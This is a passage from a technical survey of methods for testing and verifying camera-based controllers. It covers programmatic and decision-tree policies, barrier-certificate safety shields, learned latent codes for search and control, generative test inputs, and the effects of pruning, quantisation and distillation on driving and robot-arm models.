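The same group's later method combines neural and programmatic controllers during training. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) start from a simple handwritten PID program, train a neural network to correct it, and synthesise a new program that imitates the corrected version. They repeat this several times, again using 29 sensors as inputs. Over 25 training runs on each of five tracks, the resulting programs crashed in 4% to 16% of runs, compared with 24% to 92% for networks trained in the usual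 way.

The programs transferred less well to new tracks in the larger experiment. Of the 20 combinations of a training track and a different test track, there were 10 in which the programs usually finished and 2 in which the networks did.

Verma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they had tested only symbolic inputs, and that perceptual inputs were a natural next step that might raise further algorithmic difficulties. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), which returns to the TORCS benchmark, describes the same language, in which a basic function reads the value of one sensor. With such inputs, the program receives the car's position across the track as a single number and does not need a vision system to find the track's edges.

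### Decision trees for Pong

A decision tree is another kind of readable program. It consists of a series of questions, such as whether the ball is above a certain height, and each path through them ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) used a method called VIPER to train trees to imitate neural networks.

VIPER also runs the current tree and uses the network's choice as the correct action in each situation the tree reaches. It gives more weight to situations where the worst action is much worse than the best one. On the video game Pong, it produced a tree with 769 nodes that achieved a perfect score. The same kind of imitation without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes.

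The network in this experiment plays from the screen image, while the tree receives features extracted from that image, including the positions and velocities of the ball and the player's paddle. VIPER therefore imitates a pixel-based controller without processing pixels itself. Its weighting can emphasize rare, critical situations when training the tree, but only if the extracted features reveal them. If the extractor missed the ball, weighting the data could not recover that information.

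Bastani and colleagues consider symbolic inputs a reasonable restriction for safety-critical systems, because most proofs need a model of how the system moves, and that model has to use physical quantities anyway. This is a good reason to write the control program in terms of positions and speeds, but it does not show how accurately the vehicle can obtain them from a camera.

Bastani and colleagues' experiment on a simplified version of Pong shows why a program needs its own tests even when its inputs are exact. The network and the 31-node tree that imitated it both had perfect scores. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree moves the paddle back and forth and may miss the ball, though the network did not fail there. They added one node to the tree to correct the mistake, and the solver proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses.

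### Programs as safety shields

A synthesised program can also supervise the network that it imitates. Zhu and colleagues fit a linear program to a neural controller and then prove that the program is safe. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, both starting within 20 (in degrees and degrees per second), the program is

a = −12.05η − 5.87ω

where a is the control action. The pendulum fails if either quantity reaches 90. The proof relies on a function E of the state, called a barrier certificate, with three properties: E is zero or less at every starting state, E is positive at every unsafe state, and E never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control. The pendulum then can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one. If the solver finds no such function, the method adjusts the program and tries again.

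During operation, the neural network normally stays in control. Before each action, a monitor predicts the next state. If that state would have a positive E, the program's action replaces the network's. This is useful because the network may behave differently from the program, so a proof about the program does not apply to the network. Zhu and colleagues report that this arrangement typically slows the system by no more than a few percent.

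The monitor needs the current state and an accurate model of the physics. With a camera, the state would have to be estimated from images. If the estimate placed the pendulum closer to upright than it was, the monitor could approve an action that takes the pendulum out of the safe region. A designer could tighten the boundary to allow for estimation errors up to some limit, but would then have to show that the errors stay within that limit.

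### Object detectors in front of the program

Such programs usually receive camera input through a detector. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recent work on interpretable game-playing controllers assumes a neural network has already turned the colour image into a list of objects. Networks used for this include SPACE, SPOC and a version of the image-segmentation network FastSAM.

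The program then has few inputs, so the methods described above apply to it directly. The detector still has as many inputs as the camera has pixels. A proof or falsification search that covers only the program leaves the detector untested, and the detector's errors carry over into the program.

If the taxiing aircraft's detector consistently placed the centreline 5 metres too far left, the steering rule would bring the estimated distance to zero and leave the aircraft 5 metres left of the real centreline. A larger error of the same kind, such as the one a side marking caused in Chakraborty and Bansal's tests, can take the aircraft off the runway. Someone reading the program would find no fault in it, because the error is in the detector.

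Some programs also magnify errors. In the TORCS acceleration program, an error of 0.01 in the latest engine-speed reading changes the first term by 0.04 and the last term by 0.49. Engine speed comes from a sensor in the car, but a steering program of the same form that relied on a detector would react strongly whenever the detected position jumped between frames. The program's if-statement is also very sensitive to errors in position. Positions run from −1 to 1 across the track, so on a track 10 metres wide, the limit of 0.001 corresponds to 5 millimetres. A camera would rarely measure position that precisely. An error would matter little here, since the two branches differ only in their target speed, but a similar condition could decide whether a car brakes.

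Verma and colleagues tested how faulty inputs affect their 2018 programs by randomly blocking readings from the two sensors that the acceleration program uses. With half the readings missing, the program drove 1,976 metres on one track and 1,477 on the other before crashing, while the neural controller drove 21 and 71 metres. With 90% missing, the program's distances fell to 200 and 287 metres. Short programs can therefore tolerate some bad inputs better than a network does. However, a missing reading is easier to recognise than the normal-looking number a detector returns when it mistakes a road marking for the centreline.

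For a decision tree, a tester can calculate how large an error is harmless. For five states in Pong, Bastani and colleagues computed how far all the features could change before the tree might choose a different action. The limits ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 in the features' own units, and each took less than three seconds to compute. The same calculation for a neural network with the same features took 12 to 649 seconds at four of the states and timed out after an hour at the fifth.

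A detector whose errors stay below 0.5 could not change the tree's action in any of those five states. Confirming that limit requires testing the detector on images, and there are as many possible images as before. The limit also applies to only one decision at a time. If the program outputs a continuous command such as a steering angle, smaller errors can still add up over many frames.

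## Experiments that search or control through a learned code

A detector's outputs have familiar meanings, but someone has to decide beforehand which objects and quantities it reports. With a learned code, training determines what information is kept. An encoder network compresses each image to a few numbers, and a synthesis tool can build a controller that takes those numbers as input. A tester can also search over the numbers if a second network can turn them back into an image.

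### Variational autoencoders

Many of these experiments use a variational autoencoder (VAE). It consists of an encoder and a decoder, which learn together from a collection of examples. For each example x:

1. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of the code.
2. The code z is a random draw from the normal distributions with these means and standard deviations.
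3. The decoder turns z into x′, an approximation of x.
4. The training algorithm adjusts both networks to reduce the loss, which is the reconstruction error between x and x′ plus a penalty.

The penalty, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution in step 2 is from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each coordinate it equals

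½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 6.3 when μ = 3 and σ = 0.1. Without the penalty, the encoder could give every example a precise code far from all the others, and the decoder would not be trained on the points in between. The penalty draws the codes together around zero and makes them overlap, so neighbouring codes have to decode to similar outputs. A tester can then draw each coordinate from a standard normal distribution and usually get something that resembles the training examples. *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025) uses a VAE for this reason. An ordinary autoencoder, which has no penalty, suits compression better than generation.

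Unlike t-SNE, a trained VAE provides a code for every new frame and an image for every new code.

### Driving on 32 numbers

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed in *World Models* (2018) how much such a code can shrink a controller. Their simulated car drives around randomly generated tracks and receives colour frames of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 values. They trained a VAE on frames from random driving, which reduced each frame to 32 numbers. A second network, with a memory, learned to predict the next code from earlier codes and actions. The controller is a linear rule that computes steering, acceleration and braking from the 32 code values and the second network's 256 memory values. It has 3 × (32 + 256 + 1) = 867 coefficients, while the same rule on raw pixels would have 3 × (12,288 + 1) = 36,867.

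An evolutionary search chose the 867 coefficients. The car averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, above the 900 at which the task counts as solved. With the 32 code values alone, it averaged 632, and its scores varied widely from track to track. A single frame does not show how fast the car is moving or turning, and the memory can supply some of that information.

If the number of trial runs grows in proportion to the number of coefficients, the code reduces the number of runs by a factor of roughly 40. The code also moves the difficult part of the task into the encoder, which has millions of weights, although gradients make those much easier to train. The resulting program is short but hard to read, because an engineer can interpret a coefficient of 0.3 on "distance from the centreline" but not on the seventeenth code value.

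Later world models often leave out the decoder. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, LeWorldModel, which compresses a frame of 224 by 224 pixels to 192 numbers and learns by predicting the next code instead of rebuilding the image. A planner, rather than a fitted controller, searches for a series of actions whose predicted final code is close to the code of a goal image. In simulation, this method pushed a T-shaped block into a given position in 87% of 300 attempts.

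### VISION-SLS: a guarantee that depends on the code

A high average score does not show that a controller is safe. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, used a learned code to design controllers with a safety guarantee. Their encoder passes each image through DINOv2, an existing general-purpose vision network, and a small trained network then reduces the result to a short code y. They trained this network together with a matrix C so that

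y = Cx + error

where x is the state. If C simply copied the car's position, for example, a car at 3.0 metres with a code of 3.2 would have an error of 0.2. The training objective also favours codes that determine the full state when the controller combines several steps. Leeman and colleagues avoided training by reconstruction because autoencoders often keep eye-catching details that have no bearing on control, which would make the error harder to bound.

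They then measured the errors on a set of calibration images and fitted a polynomial b(x) that lies above nearly all of them. The bound depends on the state because a camera can locate a vehicle better in some places than in others.

The controller follows a planned path and corrects its actions in proportion to the differences between the received and expected codes. An optimiser chooses the path and the correction coefficients together. It also computes a tube around the path, which is a set of states meant to contain every possible run. The whole tube must stay clear of obstacles. Since large errors widen the tube, the optimiser tends to choose routes where the camera works well.

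The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- Disturbances to the motion and noise in the measurements stay within known limits.
- The equations of motion are smooth (twice continuously differentiable).
- A known formula bounds the error from replacing these equations with linear ones near the planned path.
- The error in the code never exceeds the calibrated bound b(x).

Only the last assumption concerns images specifically, and Leeman and colleagues checked it by testing the bound at 500 random states of a simulated car. The bound held at 91.4% of them after calibration with 50 images, and at 99% with 500 or 1,500. A planned run lasts 30 steps, so if the bound failed independently at 1% of steps, about one run in four would contain at least one failure. Most such failures would do no harm, because the tube allows for the worst permitted error at every step.

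In one VISION-SLS experiment, a car had to cross a parking lot using 512 by 512 pixel images from an overhead camera. Over 750 runs, the car reached its goal in 98.53% and violated a constraint in 1.6% (12 runs). A controller that planned as if its observations were perfect succeeded in 93.47% and violated a constraint in 6.53%. There should have been no violations if all the assumptions held, so the 12 runs give some idea of how well the calibrated guarantee holds in practice. In a simulated quadrotor task with an onboard camera, both controllers succeeded every time, although VISION-SLS had narrower tubes.

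Leeman and colleagues also controlled a simulated humanoid with 59 state variables, using joint and position measurements instead of a camera. That experiment shows that the optimiser can handle a large state, but it provides no evidence about images. A small wheeled robot used its onboard camera to complete three runs in an office and stayed inside the computed tubes each time.

The bound is most reliable under conditions similar to those in which the calibration images were taken. A new environment requires a new calibration, but Leeman and colleagues argue that the encoder may not need retraining.

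### Searching over encoded scenarios

For testing, the decoder matters more than the encoder, because the simulator has to run whatever the search proposes. RILaST, a method by Humeniuk and Khomh, searches over VAE codes and found roughly 3 to 4.6 times as many failures as most of the methods they compared it with. However, it encodes scenario descriptions, not images. In one task, 19 numbers describe up to three box-shaped obstacles in front of a drone. In the other, 17 curvature values describe a road for a simulated car, whose driving software knows the road's exact geometry and does not use a camera. The codes also have 19 and 17 coordinates, so encoding does not reduce the number of variables in the search.

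The method has three stages:

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, produces 10,000 scenarios that look difficult by a cheap measure. For the drone, this is the length of the path that a planning algorithm finds around the obstacles. For the car, it is the sharpest bend.
2. A VAE learns to encode and decode these scenarios.
3. Another genetic algorithm searches over the codes. It decodes each one, runs the scenario in the simulator and uses the robustness value to guide the search.

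The drone fails if it comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. With 200 simulations per search, RILaST found 4.64 times as many failures as a genetic algorithm working on the original 19 numbers and 12.2 times as many as random search, but only 59% more than AmbieGen, an earlier tool. Another tool, TUMB, found 33% more failures than RILaST, but its failures were much less varied. The car fails if more than 85% of it leaves the lane. In two hours of testing on the car, RILaST found 3 to 4.7 times as many failures as each competitor, with about the same variety.

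Humeniuk and Khomh also trained VAEs on random scenarios, which separates the effect of the code from the effect of the difficult examples. For the drone, searching this code was no better than searching the original numbers with the same genetic operators. For the car, it found 71% more failures than the best search on the original numbers. Codes learned from difficult scenarios did far better in both tasks. Much of the gain therefore comes from what the engineers already knew about difficult scenarios, which the VAE builds into the search space. This knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because AmbieGen uses the same measure of difficulty to choose which scenarios to simulate and still found fewer failures.

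The comparison excludes preparation time. Generating the difficult scenarios took 4.7 hours for the drone and 0.9 hours for the car, and training took about nine minutes for each. A search of 200 drone simulations takes 13 to 17 hours, so preparation adds roughly a third to the first search and nothing to later ones. For the car, preparation adds about an hour to a two-hour search, which is unlikely to account for a threefold difference.

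Shorter codes would have saved few coordinates. For the difficult scenarios, the VAE could drop only from 19 coordinates to 16, or from 17 to 14, before some reconstructions differed noticeably from the originals. A list of obstacle positions has little of the redundancy that neighbouring pixels have. The code's advantage is how it arranges the scenarios. Changing one coordinate of the road code turned a left-hand bend into a right-hand one, whereas making the same change in the original representation would require changing many curvature values at once.

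A generator can also learn during the search, without examples collected in advance. In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, Peltomäki and Porres (2025) start with a few random tests and train a network to predict an input's robustness value. They then train a generator to turn random codes into inputs for which the first network predicts a violation, run one of these inputs on the real system, and add the result to the training data. They report that this works about as well as the tools in the yearly falsification competition. Their inputs are throttle and brake signals or a few starting angles, for which any value within the permitted range is a legitimate test, but the same training would not keep generated images plausible.

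### How many generated tests are valid

A generated test is useful only if it is valid, meaning that it could occur and has a known correct response. Even RILaST's VAE sometimes turned a valid scenario into one with overlapping obstacles or an impossibly sharp bend. A quick geometric check can reject these scenarios before simulation, but images have no equally simple check.

Researchers have mainly studied this problem with image classifiers, which are easier to test than a vehicle in a closed loop. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search the codes of generative adversarial networks (GANs) for images that confuse a classifier. A GAN trains one network to generate images from random codes while training a second to distinguish them from real ones. The codes have 100 numbers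 for handwritten digits of 784 pixels and 80 for small colour photographs with 3,072 values. Up to 35% of the 1.5 million digit images generated in the search confused the classifier, depending on the score that guided the search. The best rate for the photographs was 75%.

Such rates describe only the classifier's response. If the tester requests a 9 and the generator produces an image closer to a 4, a classifier that outputs "4" disagrees with the requested label but has not made a mistake. Someone has to look at the image to tell whether the classifier was wrong.

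Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, had people do this. They blended the code of one class with the code of another until the classifier changed its answer, and discarded images that failed automatic checks of confidence and similarity. Human reviewers then judged whether the remaining images still showed the intended class. The experiment varied a setting called truncation, which moves each code w towards the average code w̄:

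w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

At ψ = 1 the code does not change, and at ψ = 0.6 it moves 40% of the way to the average code. Codes near the average tend to give more typical, realistic images. The table compares these two settings, with 25 images for review at each. Diversity is the average perceptual difference between the valid images.

| Images | ψ | Valid, out of 25 | Starting codes needed | Diversity |
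|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.0 | 11 | 504 | 0.194 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.6 | 20 | 455 | 0.152 |
| Clothing | 1.0 | 23 | 431 | 0.240 |
| Clothing | 0.6 | 24 | 392 | 0.166 |
| Colour photographs | 1.0 | 13 | 275 | 0.424 |
| Colour photographs | 0.6 | 17 | 158 | 0.383 |

The reviewers rejected more than half of the digit images generated without truncation, even though all of these images had passed the automatic checks. Truncation raised the share of valid images but made them more alike, so a tester who relies on it heavily will miss unusual failures. A version that lowered ψ for each code only as far as necessary found 15 valid digit failures from just 161 starting codes, with a diversity of 0.252. The samples are so small that a single image changes a validity rate by four percentage points.

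Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for road scenes in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*. They searched the codes of a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, for changes such as shadows or wet surfaces that mislead a network mapping the road from camera images. In the changed scenes, the network missed 57.7% of the road boundaries it would otherwise have detected. Two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, classified 80% to 84% of the changed scenes as realistic, compared with 97% to 99% of unaltered photographs.

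Wang and colleagues had to restrict the search so that the generator kept the original road layout. Otherwise the generator could change the number of lanes, and the original map would no longer match the image. Any search over image codes has this problem because an image generator, unlike a scene simulator, keeps no record of where each lane and vehicle is, so someone must separately establish what the image shows.

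### What the codes leave out

The distant-pedestrian calculation suggested that an encoder trained to reconstruct images could drop small objects. Ha and Schmidhuber saw something similar. Their VAE failed to reproduce some road tiles that mattered for driving, while in another game it faithfully reproduced irrelevant brick patterns on the walls. The car still reached its target score, so the lost tiles did little harm. Losing a pedestrian would be more serious, and it would show up in an average score only if pedestrians appeared often enough in the tests.

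Encoders trained on prediction can weight the objects in an image differently. Bhosikar and colleagues altered one object at a time in the block-pushing task and measured how far LeWorldModel's code moved. Moving the block by one pixel shifted the code about three times as far as moving the agent that pushes it. Giving one scene the block position and angle of another accounted for 99% of the squared distance between their codes. The code therefore gives great weight to the block, which matters most for the task but covers only part of the image.

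Distances between codes are informative only at short range. Moving the block 16 pixels from its original position shifts the code by 59% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, and moving it 32 pixels shifts the code by 88%. Beyond that, a change in the distance to a goal is little guide to whether a search that tries to reduce it is making progress.

This code would also be awkward for a linear program sketch. The block's position consists of two numbers, but capturing 90% of the code's response to it takes 52 dimensions. As the block crosses the image, the direction in which the code moves changes, and after 32 pixels it has little in common with the original. A linear rule with fixed coefficients might therefore estimate the block's position well in one part of the image and badly in another. Leeman and colleagues avoid this by training their code to be a linear function of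 the state.

No training method can recover what the camera did not record. In the parking-lot experiment, Leeman and colleagues placed an almost opaque cover over the middle of the scene. The measured errors were larger there, so the calibrated bound was too, and the planner routed the car around the covered area. A controller designed for perfect observations kept the car under the cover for longer, and its position estimate became less certain. The planner could avoid the area because the calibration data included the true state, which showed where the code was unreliable. If nobody measures a quantity during calibration, such as the grip of an icy road, nobody will notice that it is missing from the code.

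### Small image changes that move the code far

By the aliasing argument, a controller cannot respond correctly to two different situations that share a code. An encoder can also make the opposite error by giving very different codes to two images that look the same. Bhosikar and colleagues found that they could make LeWorldModel's encoder encode the block at an entirely different position by changing each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255, too little for a person to notice. The changes reduced planning success from 87% to 32%. Random noise twice as large had a negligible effect.

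As in the linear example, many tiny pixel changes add up when aligned. LeWorldModel's code has only 192 numbers, but the encoder computes them from 150,528 pixel values. Finding the harmful changes required access to the encoder's weights, and ordinary camera noise is unlikely to produce them by chance.

LeWorldModel's training includes a term that keeps the codes close to a normal distribution, much like the penalty in a VAE. This did not prevent the problem, because the term controls how the codes of ordinary images are spread out but does not limit how far a code can move when its image changes slightly. A bound calibrated on ordinary images, as in VISION-SLS, does not cover these altered images either. Leeman and colleagues say that tools for proving properties of neural networks could supply a rigorous bound, but that such bounds are often too conservative to be practical.

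What a code-based test can detect depends on where the code enters the system. A tester who feeds codes straight into the controller skips the encoder, so the results can't show encoder errors. A tester who decodes each code into an image and runs the whole system also tests the encoder, but only on images the decoder can produce. For the racing car, either search would choose 32 numbers per frame, but the encoder in the car would still receive 12,288, including combinations the decoder can't produce.

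## Experiments with compressed and distilled controllers

Model compression would produce the compact proxy network that Shi and colleagues suggested for image inputs. The term covers several operations, each of which helps with a different part of the problem.

### What each kind of compression shrinks

Pruning removes weights from a network, and quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. Neither changes the input, so a search over pixels has as many variables as before.

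Pruning and quantisation can reduce running time and memory use, but not always both. *RLRC* (2025) tested them on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Removing individual weights barely affected performance, but saved almost no time or memory without special acceleration. Removing whole units made the model faster but harmed performance more. Quantisation mainly saved memory. A pruned network may also be easier to verify because it has fewer units to analyse, but the proof still has to cover the same pixels.

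Distillation trains a new, smaller network to reproduce the outputs of the original. If the new network also takes a smaller image, it runs faster, is easier to analyse and leaves fewer pixels to search. Halving the height and width of the taxiing image would cut its 128 values to 32. The new network can't respond to detail that the smaller image lacks.

The new network can also take the state as input instead of the image. A search or proof then involves only a few state variables, but such a network can replace the original only during analysis.

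The number of variables in a search over scene parameters does not depend on the controller, so compressing the controller helps the search only if it shortens the trials.

### How much time a faster controller can save

Suppose simulation and rendering take 70% of each trial and the controller takes the other 30%. Making the controller k times faster speeds up testing by a factor of

1 / (0.7 + 0.3/k)

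As k grows, the speedup approaches 1/0.7, so even an infinitely fast controller would make testing only 1.43 times faster. Shi and colleagues cite neural controllers that take 4 to 50 times as long to run as linear ones. In this example, replacing such a network with a linear controller would make testing 1.29 to 1.42 times faster.

A controller that takes the state as input can exceed the limit because it also makes rendering unnecessary. If rendering accounts for 50 of the 70 percentage points, only 20% of the original time remains, and testing could be up to five times faster. The tester still has to render images to check failures on the original controller.

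A similar limit applies on board a vehicle. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, removed 39.4% of the parameters of Alpamayo-1.5-10B, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. The pruned model ran 1.37 times as fast as the original, compared with 1.65 times if running time had fallen in proportion to size.

### Smaller networks for driving and drones

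*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt to make image-based controllers verifiable. A developer lists the layers to drop or shrink, and a program builds the smaller network and trains it to copy the original.

One of the networks Shriver and colleagues tested, DAVE-2, has 82,669 neurons and steers a car using colour images of 100 by 100 pixels. They wanted to prove ten properties, each requiring the steering angle for one test image to stay within 10 degrees of the correct angle if no pixel value changes by more than 2. The verification tool Neurify ran for an average of 5.6 hours on each property without proving or disproving any of them. After Shriver and colleagues removed two layers from the network, Neurify proved all ten in under three hours each. The smaller network's mean squared error relative to the original was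 0.003.

The other network, DroNet, flies a drone using greyscale images of 200 by 200 pixels. In one experiment, Shriver and colleagues removed several layers and shrank the image to 10 by 10 pixels, which cut the input from 40,000 values to 100. A tool called Planet finished none of its 20 checks on the original network within a day each, but finished three on the smaller one. Another tool, ERAN, settled all 20 on a different reduced version in roughly ten minutes each, so the choice of tool mattered as well as the size of the input. ERAN found that 12 of the 20 properties were false for that version.

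These results hold only for the smaller networks. Shriver and colleagues therefore propose putting the smaller network in the vehicle if it is accurate enough. The proofs do not show that a network is accurate. A version of DAVE-2 without its convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, satisfied all ten properties even though its error was about 20 times that of the version above. A network that always steers straight ahead would also satisfy the property for any image whose correct angle is less than 10 degrees.

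### How small action errors grow

When a small controller stands in for the original, its actions differ slightly from the original's at each step. To see what this does over a whole run, start both controllers from the same state. Let s be the state under the original controller u and ŝ the state under the small controller û. Here u(s) means the action that the original takes when it sees the image from state s. Assume that:

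- the two actions differ by at most δ in every state the original visits;
- changing the action by one unit changes the next state by at most b;
- one step under the small controller multiplies the distance between two states by at most L.

If e is the distance between s and ŝ, the distance after the next step is

|f(s, u(s)) − f(ŝ, û(ŝ))| ≤ |f(s, u(s)) − f(s, û(s))| + |f(s, û(s)) − f(ŝ, û(ŝ))| ≤ bδ + L·e

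The first term is new error from the difference in actions, and the second is old error carried forward. Starting from zero, the distance after T steps is at most

bδ · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1))

This equals bδT if L = 1 and bδ(L^T − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise.

Suppose the difference in actions adds at most 1 centimetre of error per step, so bδ = 0.01 metres. With L = 1.1, the bound is 1 centimetre after one step, 2.1 after two and 3.3 after three. The table shows the bound for longer runs, in metres.

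| L | After 20 steps | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 30.3 |

If the loop shrinks differences (L below 1), the error cannot exceed bδ/(1 − L), however long the run. If the loop stretches them, a difference too small to notice in one frame can eventually put the two vehicles far apart. These are worst cases, and in practice errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But δ has to be the largest disagreement along the run, so an average error measured on recorded images cannot replace it.

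### Bridging Dimensions

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, used distilled controllers to analyse image-based ones with tools designed for a few state variables. They combine a formal proof about the small controllers with a statistical estimate of how far these differ from the original:

1. Divide the starting states into regions and train a small state-based controller for each, using recorded pairs of states and original actions. The training also favours controllers whose output changes slowly with the state, because this keeps the later calculations tight.
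2. Use reachability analysis to compute a tube containing every state the system can reach under the small controller.
3. Simulate both controllers from random starting states and record how much they disagree in each run.
4. Turn these disagreements into a bound and widen the tube by it.
5. If the widened tube ends inside the target set, declare the region safe. If it does not, train a slower-changing controller or split the region and try again.

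Step 4 uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. With 60 runs and a confidence of 95%, the bound is the 58th smallest of the 60 disagreements (61 × 0.95 = 57.95, rounded up). The disagreement in a new run from a random start in the same region then stays within this bound with a probability of at least 95%.

Geng and colleagues tried two measures of disagreement. The trajectory bound is based on the largest distance between the two systems' states at the same moment, and they add it to the finished tube. The action bound is based on the largest difference between the two controllers' actions. Geng and colleagues add this bound to the range of possible actions at every step, so the extra width can build up, as in the table above.

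Geng and colleagues tested three standard simulated tasks: bringing a pendulum close to upright within 30 steps, driving an underpowered car up a hill within 60 steps, and balancing a pole on a cart for 20 steps. The original controllers take a 64 by 64 pixel image, plus the velocity as a number. The small controllers have two layers of 20 neurons and take only the state. To find out which starting states were really safe, the researchers divided the states into small cells and simulated ten runs from each cell. The table shows the percentage of truly safe cells that each method declared safe. The "samples only" method applies conformal prediction directly to the original controller, without small controllers or proofs. "Several" means four controllers for the pendulum and the pole, and ten for the car.

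| Task | Samples only | Trajectory bound, one controller | Trajectory bound, several | Action bound, one controller | Action bound, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6 | 46.6 | 79.4 | 6.0 | 40.5 |
| Car on a hill | 46.9 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 10.5 | 26.6 |
| Pole on a cart | 67.0 | 72.3 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 72.4 |

At least 96% of the cells that each method declared safe really were safe, above the 95% that Geng and colleagues asked for. Using several controllers helped most with the action bound, because a single controller could not match the original's actions closely everywhere. Each analysis took about six hours.

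They also added random noise to the state before rendering, so that the camera image no longer corresponded exactly to the state. For the pendulum, with several controllers and the trajectory bound, the share of safe cells declared safe fell to 67% with slight noise and 53% with noise ten times larger. Noise therefore made the method less useful, but nearly all its "safe" verdicts were still correct.

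*Bridging Dimensions* claims that, with 95% probability, the widened tube contains every run of the original controller from the region. This does not follow from conformal prediction, which covers only one new run from a random start. The difference matters for rare failures. Suppose the two controllers disagree badly on 3% of the starting states in a region. A sample of 60 runs has a 73% chance of including at most two of these states, in which case the 58th smallest disagreement does not reflect them. The tube would usually leave out the runs in which the original controller behaves unexpectedly.

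Geng and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling gives a weaker guarantee than an exhaustive formal proof. The guarantee covers only runs from the same distribution as the samples, so it does not extend to new lighting or a new camera. Their method also needs the true state for every training image, which they expect engineers to collect in an instrumented test facility. Their tasks are far simpler than driving. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) studies similar tasks and a braking system in the driving simulator CARLA, but it replaces the camera with a learned model instead of distilling the controller.

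### What compression changes in driving

If a compressed controller will also be used in the vehicle, testers need to know whether it still behaves like the original. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, tested a simulated driving system at several stages of compression. The system's vision networks and filters turn each camera frame into 29 numbers, and a small network, the only part they compressed, turns these into speed and steering commands.

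The system had to pass five tests: following a lane on a small loop, following one on a larger loop, handling crossing pedestrians, obeying a stop sign, and handling pedestrians and a stop sign together. After pruning removed 91.6% of the network's parameters, the system failed all five. Distillation from the original network restored all five abilities when the training examples covered every test evenly, but only some when the examples came from fewer tests.

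Quantising the restored network to 8-bit integers made it fail again in some of the tests where the car has to stop and then drive on. It still passed every test with 16-bit floating-point numbers. The original, unpruned network passed all five tests even after 8-bit quantisation. A quantisation method that is safe for one network can therefore be unsafe for a pruned copy of it, even if the copy passes every test at full precision. Irfan and colleagues also found that the driving could get worse while the numerical error in the commands stayed well within tolerance.

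Pruning can damage one ability while preserving another. In Alpamayo, Kim and colleagues found that the units important for reasoning only partly overlap with those important for planning a path. The planned path got worse when they kept only the reasoning units, and the written reasoning broke down when they kept only the path-planning units. Keeping any unit important for either task worked better. With 24% of the parameters removed, the model retained 94% of its original score on questions about driving scenes.

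Kim and colleagues measured each unit's importance as its average effect over 100 driving clips. Pruning by this average could remove units that matter only in rare events. For example, if removing a unit has an effect of 1 in the only clip with a pedestrian and no effect in the other 99, its average importance is 0.01, so it ranks below a unit with an effect of 0.02 in every clip. If no clip contains a pedestrian, the unit's measured importance is zero. They did not test for this problem, but it is a reason to check a pruned controller separately on rare events.

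### What compression changes in robot arms

Studies of robot arms show more directly what happens under unfamiliar conditions. Many use LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with changes such as a moved camera, different lighting or a new starting position. These changes are unusual for the robot, though not as rare as most serious road hazards.

In *Think Before You Distill*, Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that quantised models could perform about as well as the originals under standard conditions but much worse under changed ones. In one experiment, the robot model GR00T-N1.5 succeeded in 81.6% of the changed tasks before quantisation and 66.4% after. Elsewhere they give the figure before quantisation as 75.7%, so the drop was between about 9 and 15 percentage points.

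To find where quantisation did the damage, they compared the two models' actions in every state the quantised robot visited. The actions were close in most states and far apart in a small share. They then let the original model take over in selected states. Doing so where the models disagreed most raised the success rate from 66.4% to 73.8%, compared with 68.2% for random states and 66.2% for states where the models already agreed. Averaging the disagreement over all states would therefore mostly reflect states that made no difference to the success rate.

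*Quantizing in the Loop* (Chen, Chamadol et al., 2026) explains how such errors build up. Quantisation methods usually choose the rounded weights by minimising the error on recorded demonstrations. Suppose a unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is always near zero in the demonstrations. Rounding w₂ from 0.8 to 0.5 then adds almost no error on them. During operation, however, other small errors may take the robot into a state where x₂ is 1. The output is then wrong by 0.3, which takes the robot further from the demonstrated states.

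Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the quantisation with data that included states the quantised robot had visited. They also adjusted the compressed model so that its action-choosing part received nearly the same information as before. The table shows success rates on 1,000 LIBERO-Plus tasks per model, with about 2 bits per weight after quantisation.

| Version | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
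| Original, 16 bits | 61.8% | 76.5% |
| Best earlier method | 55.9% | 72.6% |
| With the robot's own states | 57.5% | 73.4% |
| With both changes | 60.4% | 74.9% |

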